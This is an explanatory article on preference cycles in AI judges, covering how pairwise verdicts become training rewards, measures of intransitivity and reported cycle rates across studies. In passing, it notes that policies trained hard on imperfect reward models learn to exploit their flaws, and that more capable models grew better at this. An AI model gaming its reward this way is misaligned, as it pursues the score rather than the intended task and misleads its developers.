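# Intransitive preferences in AI judges: how preference cycles arise and what they do to training on AI feedback

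## What is a preference cycle, and how does an AI judge's verdict become a reward?

A preference cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, sometimes produce such cycles when they compare answers two at a time. These cycles matter because several AI companies turn the comparisons into rewards for training new models. A reward is a single number attached to each answer.

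### A cycle among three answers

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and a model writes three answers. Answer A gets the physics right and covers most of it, in the prose of a textbook. Answer B is very easy to follow, but it contains a slip and leaves a good deal out. Answer C is the fullest and reads reasonably well, though it has several slips. On three criteria they rank like this:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
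|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Answer B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Answer C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A judge that picks whichever answer is better on two out of three criteria can prefer A to B (more accurate, more complete), B to C (more accurate, clearer) and C to A (clearer, more complete). Each verdict is reasonable, but together they form a preference cycle, in which no answer is best. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in elections, with voters in place of criteria.

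A judge that guesses on close pairs will also produce a cycle occasionally, without any such reasons. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, attribute the cycles they observed mainly to this kind of random error.

### Judges, verdicts and graphs

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares outputs from other models or itself. LLM judges are used because human graders are expensive and open-ended requests often have several valid answers and no answer key. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) describes them as the emerging standard for evaluating how well models follow such requests.

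AI judges commonly evaluate responses in one of two ways. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores a single response. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Some evaluations use both methods. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports, scores each report's responsiveness from 1 to 5, but compares reports in pairs on reasoning and synthesis, with five possible verdicts from clearly worse to clearly better. It uses both methods for evidence, with 106 checks on a single report's support for its claims and 38 guidelines for comparing the quality of evidence across two reports.

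Graders are asked to compare pairs because absolute quality is hard to judge. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) gives the example of a summary, whose quality depends on coherence, faithfulness and conciseness. Saying which of two summaries is better is easier than placing one summary on a scale. But separate comparisons can form a cycle, with summary A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, which can't happen when each summary has a single score.

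A judge's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A preference cycle violates this property. Violations are easy to see in a preference graph, where each response is a point and each verdict is an arrow from the winner to the loser. A cycle is a path along the arrows that leads back to where it began.

Some pairs get no arrow because the judge declares a tie. The prompt in *MatrixReward* (2026), for instance, lets the judge answer A, B or TIE on each criterion. Developers may also count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes when the two responses swap places. This often happens because of position bias, a judge's tendency to favour the response shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of quality. A tie breaks a cycle because every preference in a cycle must be strict. If the judge had declared a tie between C and A in the example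 above, the arrows would run from A to B to C and stop.

A Condorcet winner is a response that the judge prefers to every other response in direct comparison. The three answers about the sky have none. If a fourth answer beat all three, it would be the Condorcet winner, even though the other three would still form a cycle. If it lost to all three, there would still be no winner. A cycle therefore rules out a Condorcet winner only when the responses in it beat all the responses outside it.

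### From a verdict to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries different behaviours, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the reward comes from the judgments of another model or of the model being trained. The model being trained is called the policy because researchers treat it as a probability distribution over its possible responses to each prompt. Developers have three main ways to use the judge's verdicts to change those probabilities.

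One is to fit a reward model, a second model that learns to give each response a score. The usual link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives response A a strength *a* and response B a strength *b*, and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))).

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. To fit the reward model, developers collect many verdicts and adjust the scores until the recorded winners are as probable as possible. The formula allows only a single ranking, because no three numbers can satisfy *a* > *b* > *c* > *a*. It also fixes how strong the third preference must be. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C about 88% of the time.

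Once it has a reward model, the developer trains the policy to earn high scores. *FestDPO* (2026) describes the standard objective as the expected reward minus a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is there because a policy trained too hard on an imperfect score ends up exploiting the score's flaws. Early systems optimised this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which can be unstable and sensitive to its settings.

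Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Its data are pairs: for each prompt, a response that the judge chose and one that it rejected. The method rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has a known form, in which the probability of a response is its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that everything sums to one. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

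reward = β × log(policy probability / reference probability) + a constant,

and the constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two strengths, so the constant drops out. DPO puts the remaining expression into the formula in place of *a* and *b*, and adjusts the policy until the recorded verdicts are as probable as possible. No reward model appears anywhere, but the assumption of a single ranking has come along with the formula.

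The method is still in use. *Ministral 3* (2026), which covers a family of small models from the French company Mistral, describes an online version as the last stage of training. In this stage, a reward model scores the outputs of the model being trained.

The remaining way is group-relative training, which can turn verdicts into rewards without fitting a model to them first. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the best-known algorithm of this type, the policy writes several responses to one prompt, and each response's reward is compared with the group's average, as *IRPM* (2026) explains. Training makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If the judge compares every pair in the group, the simplest reward for a response is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses this scheme as a baseline for evaluating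 its own method.

If the judge ranks three responses consistently, A over B over C, their win rates are 1, ½ and 0, with an average of ½. Liu and colleagues, like many users of GRPO, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, which turns the three rewards into roughly +1.22, 0 and −1.22. These values determine whether training makes each response more or less likely, and how strongly relative to the others. In the sky example, by contrast, every answer wins one comparison and loses one.

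Comparing every pair of responses takes many calls to the judge. A group of eight responses has 28 pairs, and *MatrixReward* counts 28 calls if the judge compares each pair in one order and 56 if it compares them in both. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes both this exhaustive method and one that needs fewer calls, in which the judge compares each response only with a single "pivot" response from the group. Comparisons that all share one response cannot form a loop, so a developer who uses the pivot method will never see a cycle, though comparing the remaining pairs might reveal one.

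None of these procedures requires the judge itself to assign each response a strength. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) trains a preference model that reads both responses together and returns the probability that one beats the other. It describes this model as a more expressive version of a pointwise reward model. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) treats the Bradley-Terry model as somewhat restrictive for the same reason, and analyses a general preference model that doesn't assume transitivity. The general model requires only that the probability of A beating B and the probability of B beating A add up to one. A judge with position bias can violate even this requirement, so the study of online and offline algorithms shuffles the order of the two responses during training.

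### Responses and models

In this literature, "cycle" can also refer to a judge's preferences among whole models. Leaderboards compare models by averaging a judge's verdicts over many prompts. On average, the judge may rate model A above model B, B above C, and C above A, which is different from a cycle among three responses to one prompt.

The responses to a single prompt can form a cycle without the models forming one overall, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a judge might rank three models' responses A, B, C on one prompt, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. Each ranking is consistent, so no prompt has a cycle. But A beats B on two of the three prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so the models form a cycle overall.

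In practice, the opposite case seems to be more common, with cycles on individual instructions but none in the averaged results. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models on AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions, with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They presented each pair of responses in both orders, asked twice for each order and averaged the results. They found intransitive verdicts on individual instructions in all four trios of models that they examined closely, but no cycles among the 20 models in the averaged results. They attribute this to intransitive verdicts being a small minority, outweighed by transitive ones in the average. When they asked the judge only once per pair, with the two responses in random order, a few cycles among models appeared.

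Cycles on single prompts matter most for training. Group-relative rewards come from comparing responses to one prompt, so averaging over thousands of other prompts doesn't fix the ranking within that group. A leaderboard without cycles is therefore weak evidence that a judge will give consistent rewards.

### Who trains on pairwise verdicts

Liu and colleagues call pairwise comparison the de facto standard in RLAIF and name Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as models that use it. For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranks its own responses by comparing pairs against written rubrics. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the paper on its successor, reports extending this self-critique reward to coding and search agents, with judges that give fine-grained evaluations instead of yes-or-no rulings. Its description of the reward does not specify whether those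 judges compare responses in pairs.

Nemotron 3 is a looser example of training on AI feedback. NVIDIA classifies its judge-based stage as reinforcement learning from human feedback because the judge learned from human preference data, but during training the feedback comes from a model. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the judge reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The reward uses the ranking score only when the two helpfulness scores are equal. If both responses get a 4 and the ranking score is 2, the first response ends up with 5.5 and the second with 2.5.

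A judge that sees two responses together can still produce a cycle when it scores each one separately, because the score it gives a response can depend on the other response in the pair. For example, it could give A a 4 and B a 3, then B a 4 and C a 3, then C a 4 and A a 3.

NVIDIA's developers would rarely notice a preference cycle in their training setup. The policy writes 16 responses per prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. To save computation, the developers arrange the responses in a ring and compare each only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, and its base reward is the average of its two scores. These comparisons form a cycle only if the judge's preferences all run in the same direction around the ring, so the developers can't see cycles among fewer than 16 responses. A response's reward also depends partly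 on luck, because it varies with the two neighbours the response is compared with.

NVIDIA also trained later models with a judge that compares two responses at a time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs of responses for each prompt instead of comparing them in a ring. In its March 2026 report on Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA describes an approach similar to Nano's, with a judge that can follow stated principles. NVIDIA uses this judge throughout Super's main reinforcement learning stage and again in a separate stage near the end of training.

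NVIDIA built a larger judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026 because more capable policies had become better at exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The judge compares pairs of responses to train a specialised chat model, and Ultra then learns to imitate that model's word-by-word probabilities. Inconsistent verdicts could therefore affect Ultra indirectly, through the chat model.

Other developers have adopted variants of this idea. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a judge for tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing and summarisation. The judge decides which of two responses is better, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "YES" or "NO". ByteDance found that this made training more stable, particularly when problems with checkable answers were included in the same run, and suggests that comparing responses in pairs produces fewer extreme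 scores.

Pairwise judging is also used on tasks that have an automatic test. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent makes several attempts at a task, and the test sorts them into passes and failures. The agent then compares its own attempts in pairs, passes only with passes and failures only with failures, and marks each preference as slight, clear or strong. A cycle in those verdicts could scramble the order within a group, such as the failed attempts, but the method limits the size of the rewards so that every pass stays distinct from every failure.

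## How is a judge's intransitivity measured?

Suppose a judge compares four responses to the same prompt in pairs. It prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it prefers all three to D. Its intransitivity is 25% if we count triples of responses, because one of the four triples forms a cycle. It is 75% if we count the responses that belong to a cycle, and 100% if we count the prompts that produce one. Measures also differ on whether a tie can break transitivity.

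### Counting triples

A cycle needs at least three responses, so the most direct measure is the share of triples that form one. Four responses contain four triples. In the example, A, B and C form a cycle and every triple with D in it has a consistent order, so the share is 1 in 4. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, calculate this share for each prompt:

share of cyclic triples = number of three-response cycles / (*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6),

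where *n* is the number of responses and the divisor is the number of triples.

When every pair has a winner, each response's number of wins is enough to count the cyclic triples. In a consistent triple, exactly one response beats both others. A response with *s* wins does this in *s*(*s* − 1)/2 triples, so adding up this number over all responses gives the number of consistent triples, and the rest are cyclic. In the example, A, B and C have two wins each and D has none, so 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 of the four triples are consistent and one is cyclic.

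The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith turned this count into a coefficient of consistency, which Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply to language models that rank homeless households and emergency patients by priority. The coefficient is

ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*max,

where *T* is the number of cyclic triples and *T*max is the most that *n* responses can have: *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 if *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 if it is even. A ζ of 1 means no cycles. Four responses can have at most two cyclic triples, so the example gets 0.5.

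Developers can estimate the share of cyclic triples without comparing every pair, by using only the triples for which they have all three verdicts. If they compare a random half of the pairs, about one triple in eight is complete. NVIDIA's ring of 16 comparisons contains no complete triple, so developers can't estimate the share from it.

A judge with a high ζ isn't necessarily reliable. A judge whose choices all followed one random ranking would score 1, even if the ranking changed on the next run. Pokharel and colleagues therefore measure the agreement between repeated runs separately. Of the three models they tested, a Llama model had the highest ζ, but a Qwen model gave the most stable rankings. Neither measure tests whether the rankings are correct, since a judge that always preferred the longer response would score perfectly on both.

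Xu and colleagues also count triples, but they fix three models and look across instructions. Their percentage of non-transitive cases is

PNT = instructions on which the three verdicts are intransitive / all instructions.

Ties affect PNT. The judge's preference is a probability, and Xu and colleagues treat anything between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Three verdicts with three possible outcomes each can combine in 27 ways. Thirteen of these are consistent rankings, such as A and B tied and both above C. Of the other 14, two are cycles of strict preferences and 12 involve at least one tie. When GPT-4-Turbo judged three closely matched models, PNT was 8.45% with the tie band and 2.86% without it.

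### From triples to whole prompts

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, extend the count to larger sets. They draw random sets of *K* responses and calculate

*s*tran(*K*) = sampled sets without a cycle / all sampled sets.

Higher scores are better. The example has an *s*tran(3) of 0.75 and an *s*tran(4) of 0. For large collections of responses, the calculation uses at most 1,000 sampled sets.

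Checking sets of more than three responses can reveal cycles that don't show up in any triple. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, but the judge has given no verdict on A against C or B against D. The four responses form a cycle, but no three of them do. This can only happen when some pairs have no winner. If the judge picked a winner between A and C, there would be a cycle of three, either A, B and C (if C won) or A, C and D (if A won).

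The non-transitivity ratio in Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), *TrustJudge*, works on the same principle but counts violations instead of successes:

NTR*k* = sets of *k* responses containing a violation / all sets of *k* responses.

A set of *k* responses counts as intransitive if any three of them break transitivity, including through a tie. The share of intransitive sets grows with *k* because a larger set has more groups of three that could violate transitivity. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share was 7.2% with sets of four and 15.2% with sets of five.

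The cycle incidence rate, from *Voting with the Graph*, takes all the responses to a prompt together:

CIR = prompts with at least one cycle / all prompts × 100%.

Ties produce no arrow in the preference graph. The example prompt already counts fully towards CIR, so a second cyclic triple would add nothing. A judge can therefore have few cyclic triples and still produce a cycle on many prompts. When Gupta and Kumar had Llama-3.1-70B compare eight summaries of each document for coherence, 0.8% of triples were cyclic, but a third of the documents had at least one cycle. For group-relative training, the share of prompts with a cycle shows how many groups contain a contradiction, while the share of cyclic triples better indicates how bad the contradictions are.

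Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, count responses. They look for strongly connected components, groups in which a path along the arrows leads from any response to any other. Their measure is

share of responses in cyclic components = responses in such components / all responses,

added up over all prompts. A, B and C form a component in the example. D doesn't belong to it, because the arrows between D and the other three all run the same way, so the share is 3 in 4. Yu and colleagues draw a tie as an arrow in both directions. They leave out components with fewer than three responses and components in which every pair is tied.

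The remaining prompt-level measure concerns the top of the ranking. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, report

prompts with no Condorcet winner / all prompts

alongside the share of prompts with a cycle of any length. The example has no Condorcet winner. A developer who only wants to pick the best response could ignore a cycle that lies below such a winner, but group-relative training also uses the order of the losers.

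If every pair has a winner, a prompt without a Condorcet winner must contain a cycle. Each of its responses loses to another, so repeatedly moving from a response to one that beats it must eventually lead back to a response already visited. The share of prompts without a Condorcet winner can therefore exceed CIR only if there are ties.

Another measure, used in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking, with ties allowed. In the example, reversing one pair is enough, but the score is 2 because the formula counts the two orders of presentation as separate verdicts. The measure also captures position bias directly, because a judge that chooses whichever response comes first gives two verdicts on the same pair that cannot both fit a ranking.

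### What a coin-flipping judge would score

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing what pure guessing would produce. *K* responses form *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has two possible winners, so there are 2^(*K*(*K* − 1)/2) possible sets of verdicts if the judge declares no ties. Only *K*! of them (*K* × (*K* − 1) × … × 1) are consistent rankings. The chance that a coin-flipping judge produces a cycle is therefore

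1 − *K*! / 2^(*K*(*K* − 1)/2).

*Aligning with Logic* gives the number of possible sets of verdicts on *K* responses as 2^*K*, which must be a mistake. Five responses would then have only 32 possible sets, but the sets should include all 120 rankings of those responses.

The same kind of counting gives chance levels for the other measures:

| Responses | Possible sets of verdicts | At least one cycle | No Condorcet winner | Average share of responses in a cycle |
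|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 64 | 62.5% | 50% | 56.3% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 88.3% | 68.8% | 78.9% |
| 8 | 268,435,456 | 99.98% | 93.8% | 98.2% |

Only the share of cyclic triples has the same average under coin flips, 25%, for any number of responses. The four-response example also has a share of 25%, so by this measure it is as inconsistent as an average set of coin flips.

A CIR from groups of four can't be compared with one from groups of eight, so *Voting with the Graph* uses four responses as its standard. Ties also affect the CIR. In that study, about 92% of pairs had a winner. If a coin-flipping judge declared ties on a random 8% of pairs, it would produce a cycle in 19.5% of triples instead of 25%. A judge that called every pair a tie would be useless but have a CIR of zero, so a low CIR means little unless most pairs have a winner.

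### How strong is the violation?

All these measures treat a violation as either present or absent. If A beats B and B beats C, a win for C over A by 51% to 49% counts as much as a win by 100% to 0%. Xu and colleagues propose soft non-transitivity deviation (SNTD), which measures how large a violation is by comparing the judge's win rates with those the Bradley-Terry model would predict.

The prediction uses log-odds. If A beats C with probability *p*, the log-odds are *s*AC = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the Bradley-Terry model this is simply the difference between the two strengths, *a* − *c*. Subtracting the log-odds of B beating C removes the strength of C:

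*s*AC − *s*BC = (*a* − *c*) − (*b* − *c*) = *a* − *b*.

The results of A and B against C therefore determine how often A should beat B:

predicted P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*AC − *s*BC))).

If A beats C 88% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 2 and 1. The difference is about 1, so A should beat B about 73% of the time.

Xu and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign in the exponent. Without it, the formula predicts that A beats B only 27% of the time, even though A does better against C than B does. Their appendix includes the minus sign in the general Bradley-Terry formula but omits it again in the prediction. The error is probably only in the text, not in their calculations. With the wrong sign, even a perfectly consistent judge would get a high score, about 0.18 for win rates of 73%, 73% and 88%. Xu and colleagues report an average of only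 0.0004 for the overall win rates of their 20 models, which the wrong sign would make impossible unless nearly all the models were evenly matched.

SNTD repeats the prediction for each of the three pairs and averages the gaps between prediction and observation:

SNTD = (JSD(AB) + JSD(BC) + JSD(AC)) / 3.

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero when the predicted and observed win rates agree and, with natural logarithms, can't exceed 0.69. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time, the first two results imply that A should beat C 88% of the time, but A beats C only 27% of the time. The other two predictions are off by the same amount, and SNTD is 0.21.

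SNTD can be above zero without any cycle. In the overall results of Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were even, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. That difference makes SNTD positive, even though the three models still have a consistent ranking.

SNTD tests whether log-odds add up, which is a stronger assumption than transitivity. An overconfident judge can fail this test even when its preferences are fully transitive. If it prefers both A and B to C with 99.9% probability, the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even contest between A and B, so a 99% preference for A counts as a large deviation. SNTD is useful for judging how well a Bradley-Terry reward model could reproduce the verdicts, but a high value is not evidence of cycles.

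### When ties break transitivity

Suppose the judge prefers A to B and B to C, but declares A and C tied. Several measures count this as a violation, even though it contains no cycle of strict preferences. The table compares this case with the four-response example. For *s*tran, we assume that tied responses have no arrow between them.

| Measure | A, B and C in a cycle, all above D | A over B, B over C, A tied with C |
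|---|---|---|
| Share of cyclic triples | 1 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Share of intransitive triples, including ties (as in PNT and NTR3) | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| *s*tran(3) | 0.75 | 1 |
| Counts towards CIR | Yes | No |
| Share of responses in cyclic components | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Condorcet winner | None | None |
| Pairs to change to reach a ranking | 1 | 1 |

For Yu and colleagues, the two-way arrow between A and C completes the loop. Nothing beats A, but there is no Condorcet winner because A doesn't beat C.

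Brocai and Becker (2026) distinguish this "mixed" violation, which has two wins and a tie, from an "inequality" violation, which has two ties and a win (A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C). In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, they tested six judges on 200 school texts, compared by how easy the texts were to understand, and on 200 student essays. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for every judge. Mixed violations made up at most 4.9%, while inequality violations ranged from 3.6% to 29.3%. Wang and colleagues also found that most of their violations came from ties.

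Violations of the inequality are normal for anyone who can't perceive small differences. In 1956 Duncan Luce illustrated this with a row of cups of coffee, each containing slightly more sugar than the last. A drinker can't tell neighbouring cups apart, so has no preference between them, but may clearly prefer the cup at one end of the row to the cup at the other.

Suppose a judge declares a winner only when two responses differ in quality by more than 1 point. If A, B and C have qualities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0, it ties A with B and B with C, but prefers A to C. The judge assesses quality consistently but can't detect gaps of 0.6. Such a judge never produces a strict cycle or a mixed violation. For any responses X, Y and Z, if X beats Y and Y beats Z, each gap is above 1 point, so X is more than 2 points above Z and must beat it.

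Position bias can have the same effect. A judge might compare quality accurately but add 1 point to whichever response comes first. If the real gap is larger than 1, the better response wins in both orders. If it is smaller, whichever response comes first wins, so the developer records a tie. Once both orders are combined, this judge's results are exactly like those of the one that can't detect small differences. In Brocai and Becker's data, intransitivity had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of pairs on which swapping the order changed the judge's verdict.

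The measures exaggerate the effects of ties to different degrees. If a judge orders a long list of responses correctly but ties each one with its neighbours, Yu and colleagues would place every response in a cyclic component, because the ties provide a path from the bottom of the list back to the top. Under PNT, the tie band can make even a judge that fits the Bradley-Terry model count as intransitive. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 54%. The log-odds of the first two results add up to almost exactly those of the third, so SNTD is almost zero. But the first two results fall inside the tie band and the third falls outside it, which counts as a violation under PNT.

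Feng and colleagues treat every departure from a ranking with ties as a contradiction. Brocai and Becker argue that an inequality violation can be valid when the gap between A and C is large enough to see. Their view fits better with how rewards are calculated. If a win is worth 1 point and a tie half a point, an inequality violation gives A, B and C 1.5, 1 and 0.5 points, which is the right order. A mixed violation gives the same scores, although the judge has missed the largest of the three gaps. A strict cycle gives every response 1 point, which leaves no order among them. Inequality violations are better seen as a sign of limited precision than as faulty logic, and a study that counts them together with strict cycles will overstate how contradictory its judge is.

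Limited precision is still a problem in training, where the responses in a group come from the same model and are often close in quality. Brocai and Becker call intransitivity a weak guide to choosing a judge. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B had inequality violations in 27% of triples and GPT-5.4-nano in 10%, yet their rankings agreed with the teachers' about equally well. Across all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, however, more intransitive judges tended to rank less accurately (a correlation of −0.61). The correlation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but 12 data points are too few to rule out a real relationship.

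## How often do AI judges produce cycles?

When recent judges compare four responses to a prompt, they produce a cycle on roughly one prompt in 12 to 20. Liu and colleagues tested five judges on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced cycles on 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2%. Both models came out in late 2025. A judge that picked the winner of each comparison at random would produce cycles on 62.5% of prompts. The paper elsewhere gives the maximum as 6.7%, but that figure matches the result for Qwen3-32B with the study's main prompt.

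Other researchers have published rates from 0% to almost 68%. They count different things, so the figures in the last column below can't be compared directly.

| Study | Judge | Material | Responses compared | Treatment of ties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2; DeepSeek-V3.2 | RewardBench 2 | 4 per prompt | No arrow | 5.0%; 8.2% of prompts have a cycle |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | SummEval | 8 per document | Not allowed | 0.8–4.1% of triples are cyclic; 33–67% of documents have a cycle |
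| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | AlpacaEval | 7 per question | Arrows in both directions | 67.96% of responses are in a cyclic component |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 3 per instruction | Can break transitivity | 3.98–8.45% of instructions |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | AlpacaEval | 3 per instruction | Can break transitivity | 20.87–22.86% of instructions |
| Brocai and Becker | Six models, including GPT-5.4-nano | School texts and student essays | Triples from 200 texts | Counted separately | 0.0% of triples are strict cycles |

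### Larger groups contain more cycles

Gupta and Kumar used 30 documents from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries of news articles, with eight summaries of each. Four judges compared every pair three times on each of four criteria: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They had to answer "A" or "B". Depending on the judge and the criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic, but between a third and two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle.

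Two thirds is much higher than the 5.0% and 8.2% on RewardBench 2, mainly because the groups are larger. Eight responses contain 56 triples, while four contain only four. If four responses include a cycle, one or two of their triples are cyclic (leaving ties aside). The RewardBench 2 rates therefore imply that about 1.3% to 2.5% of triples were cyclic for GPT-5.2, and 2.1% to 4.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The rates of cyclic triples in the two studies are therefore close.

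If the responses come from the same source, the expected share of cyclic triples stays the same as a group grows, but the number of triples rises steeply. At a rate of 2%, a group of eight responses would have about one cyclic triple on average, and a group of 16, the size NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Nano, would have about 11.

Cyclic triples cluster in some documents. Mistral-Small-3.1 had the highest rate for coherence, 4.1%. If its cyclic triples had occurred independently, about 90% of the documents would have had at least one, but only half did. In the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight responses is 20. A developer who trained on such verdicts would get a consistent ranking for many groups of responses and almost no usable ranking for a few.

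The percentages are imprecise because they come from only 30 documents. Llama-3.1-70B produced a cycle on 10 of them when judging coherence, which is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 51%.

Neither study closely resembles a training run. SummEval's summaries come from different systems, and each prompt in RewardBench 2 has one response marked as best and three rejected ones. A judge that always recognises the best response can only produce a cycle among the other three. In group-relative training, all the responses come from one model, so there is rarely such a clear winner, and cycles may be more common than the RewardBench 2 rates suggest.

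Zhang and colleagues came closer to training conditions. They took 100 prompts from WildChecklists, a dataset that pairs real user requests with checklists for grading the answers, and had one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write all the responses. The judge, Qwen3-14B, scored each pair on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged its scores over both response orders and repeated queries, but still found frequent cycles in large enough groups of responses. Some prompts with a cycle still had a Condorcet winner, because the cycle was among the weaker responses. Cycles and missing Condorcet winners became less common, but did not disappear, when the judge assessed each checklist item separately.

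### How ties raise the rates

Yu and colleagues report the highest figure. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare seven models' responses to each AlpacaEval question, and 67.96% of the responses fell in a cyclic component. That figure is an average over the five parts of AlpacaEval, which ranged from 63.68% to 75.36%.

Yu and colleagues draw ties as two-way arrows, so a single tie can pull many responses into a cyclic component. Their result therefore doesn't show that the judge contradicted itself on two thirds of its comparisons. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses in a consistent order, except that it ties the first with the fifth. The arrows lead from the first response down to the fifth, and the tie leads back to the first. Five of the seven responses, or 71%, are then in a cyclic component, although the strict preferences contain no cycle.

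The results of Xu and colleagues show how much ties can matter. Theirs was the first study to identify the problem, according to Yu and colleagues, and its judges are now old. It covers four trios of models, each on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. The main results use the tie band, so they include violations that involve ties. An appendix repeats the count without it, which leaves almost only strict cycles:

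| Models compared (AlpacaEval score) | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
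| Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

Most of the violations disappear without the tie band. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average violation rate over the four trios falls from about 22% to 1.3%. Brocai and Becker's 0.0% fits this pattern, since they counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the presentation order.

Strict cycles are therefore uncommon. They make up between 0% and 3% of triples in the studies that combine both orders, and 0.8% to 4.1% in Gupta and Kumar's study, where the judge had to pick a winner every time. The large numbers arise because the groups are large or because ties count as violations.

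### Close contests and weaker judges

Judges produce more cycles when the responses are of similar quality. GPT-4-Turbo produced a strict cycle on two of the 805 instructions for the first trio in the table, where the models are far apart. It produced 23 for the last trio, where the models are within five percentage points of each other. Xu and colleagues also checked every trio among their 20 models and found the most intransitivity where the models had similar scores.

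SummEval provides weaker evidence for the same pattern. Nearly all its summaries are fluent, so a judge has little basis for preferring one to another on fluency. On average across the four judges, 2.9% of triples were cyclic for fluency and about 2.1% for each of the other criteria. But Mistral-Small-3.1 had cycles on more documents for consistency (63%) than for fluency (53%), contrary to Gupta and Kumar's statement that fluency was consistently the worst.

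The share of cyclic triples varied more by judge than by criterion. Averaged over the four criteria, it ranged from 1.6% for Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% for Mistral-Small-3.1, a wider gap than the one between fluency and the other criteria. They also conclude that the criterion matters more than the judge, which holds for another part of their study, on how far a judge's scores can be trusted, but not for the cycles.

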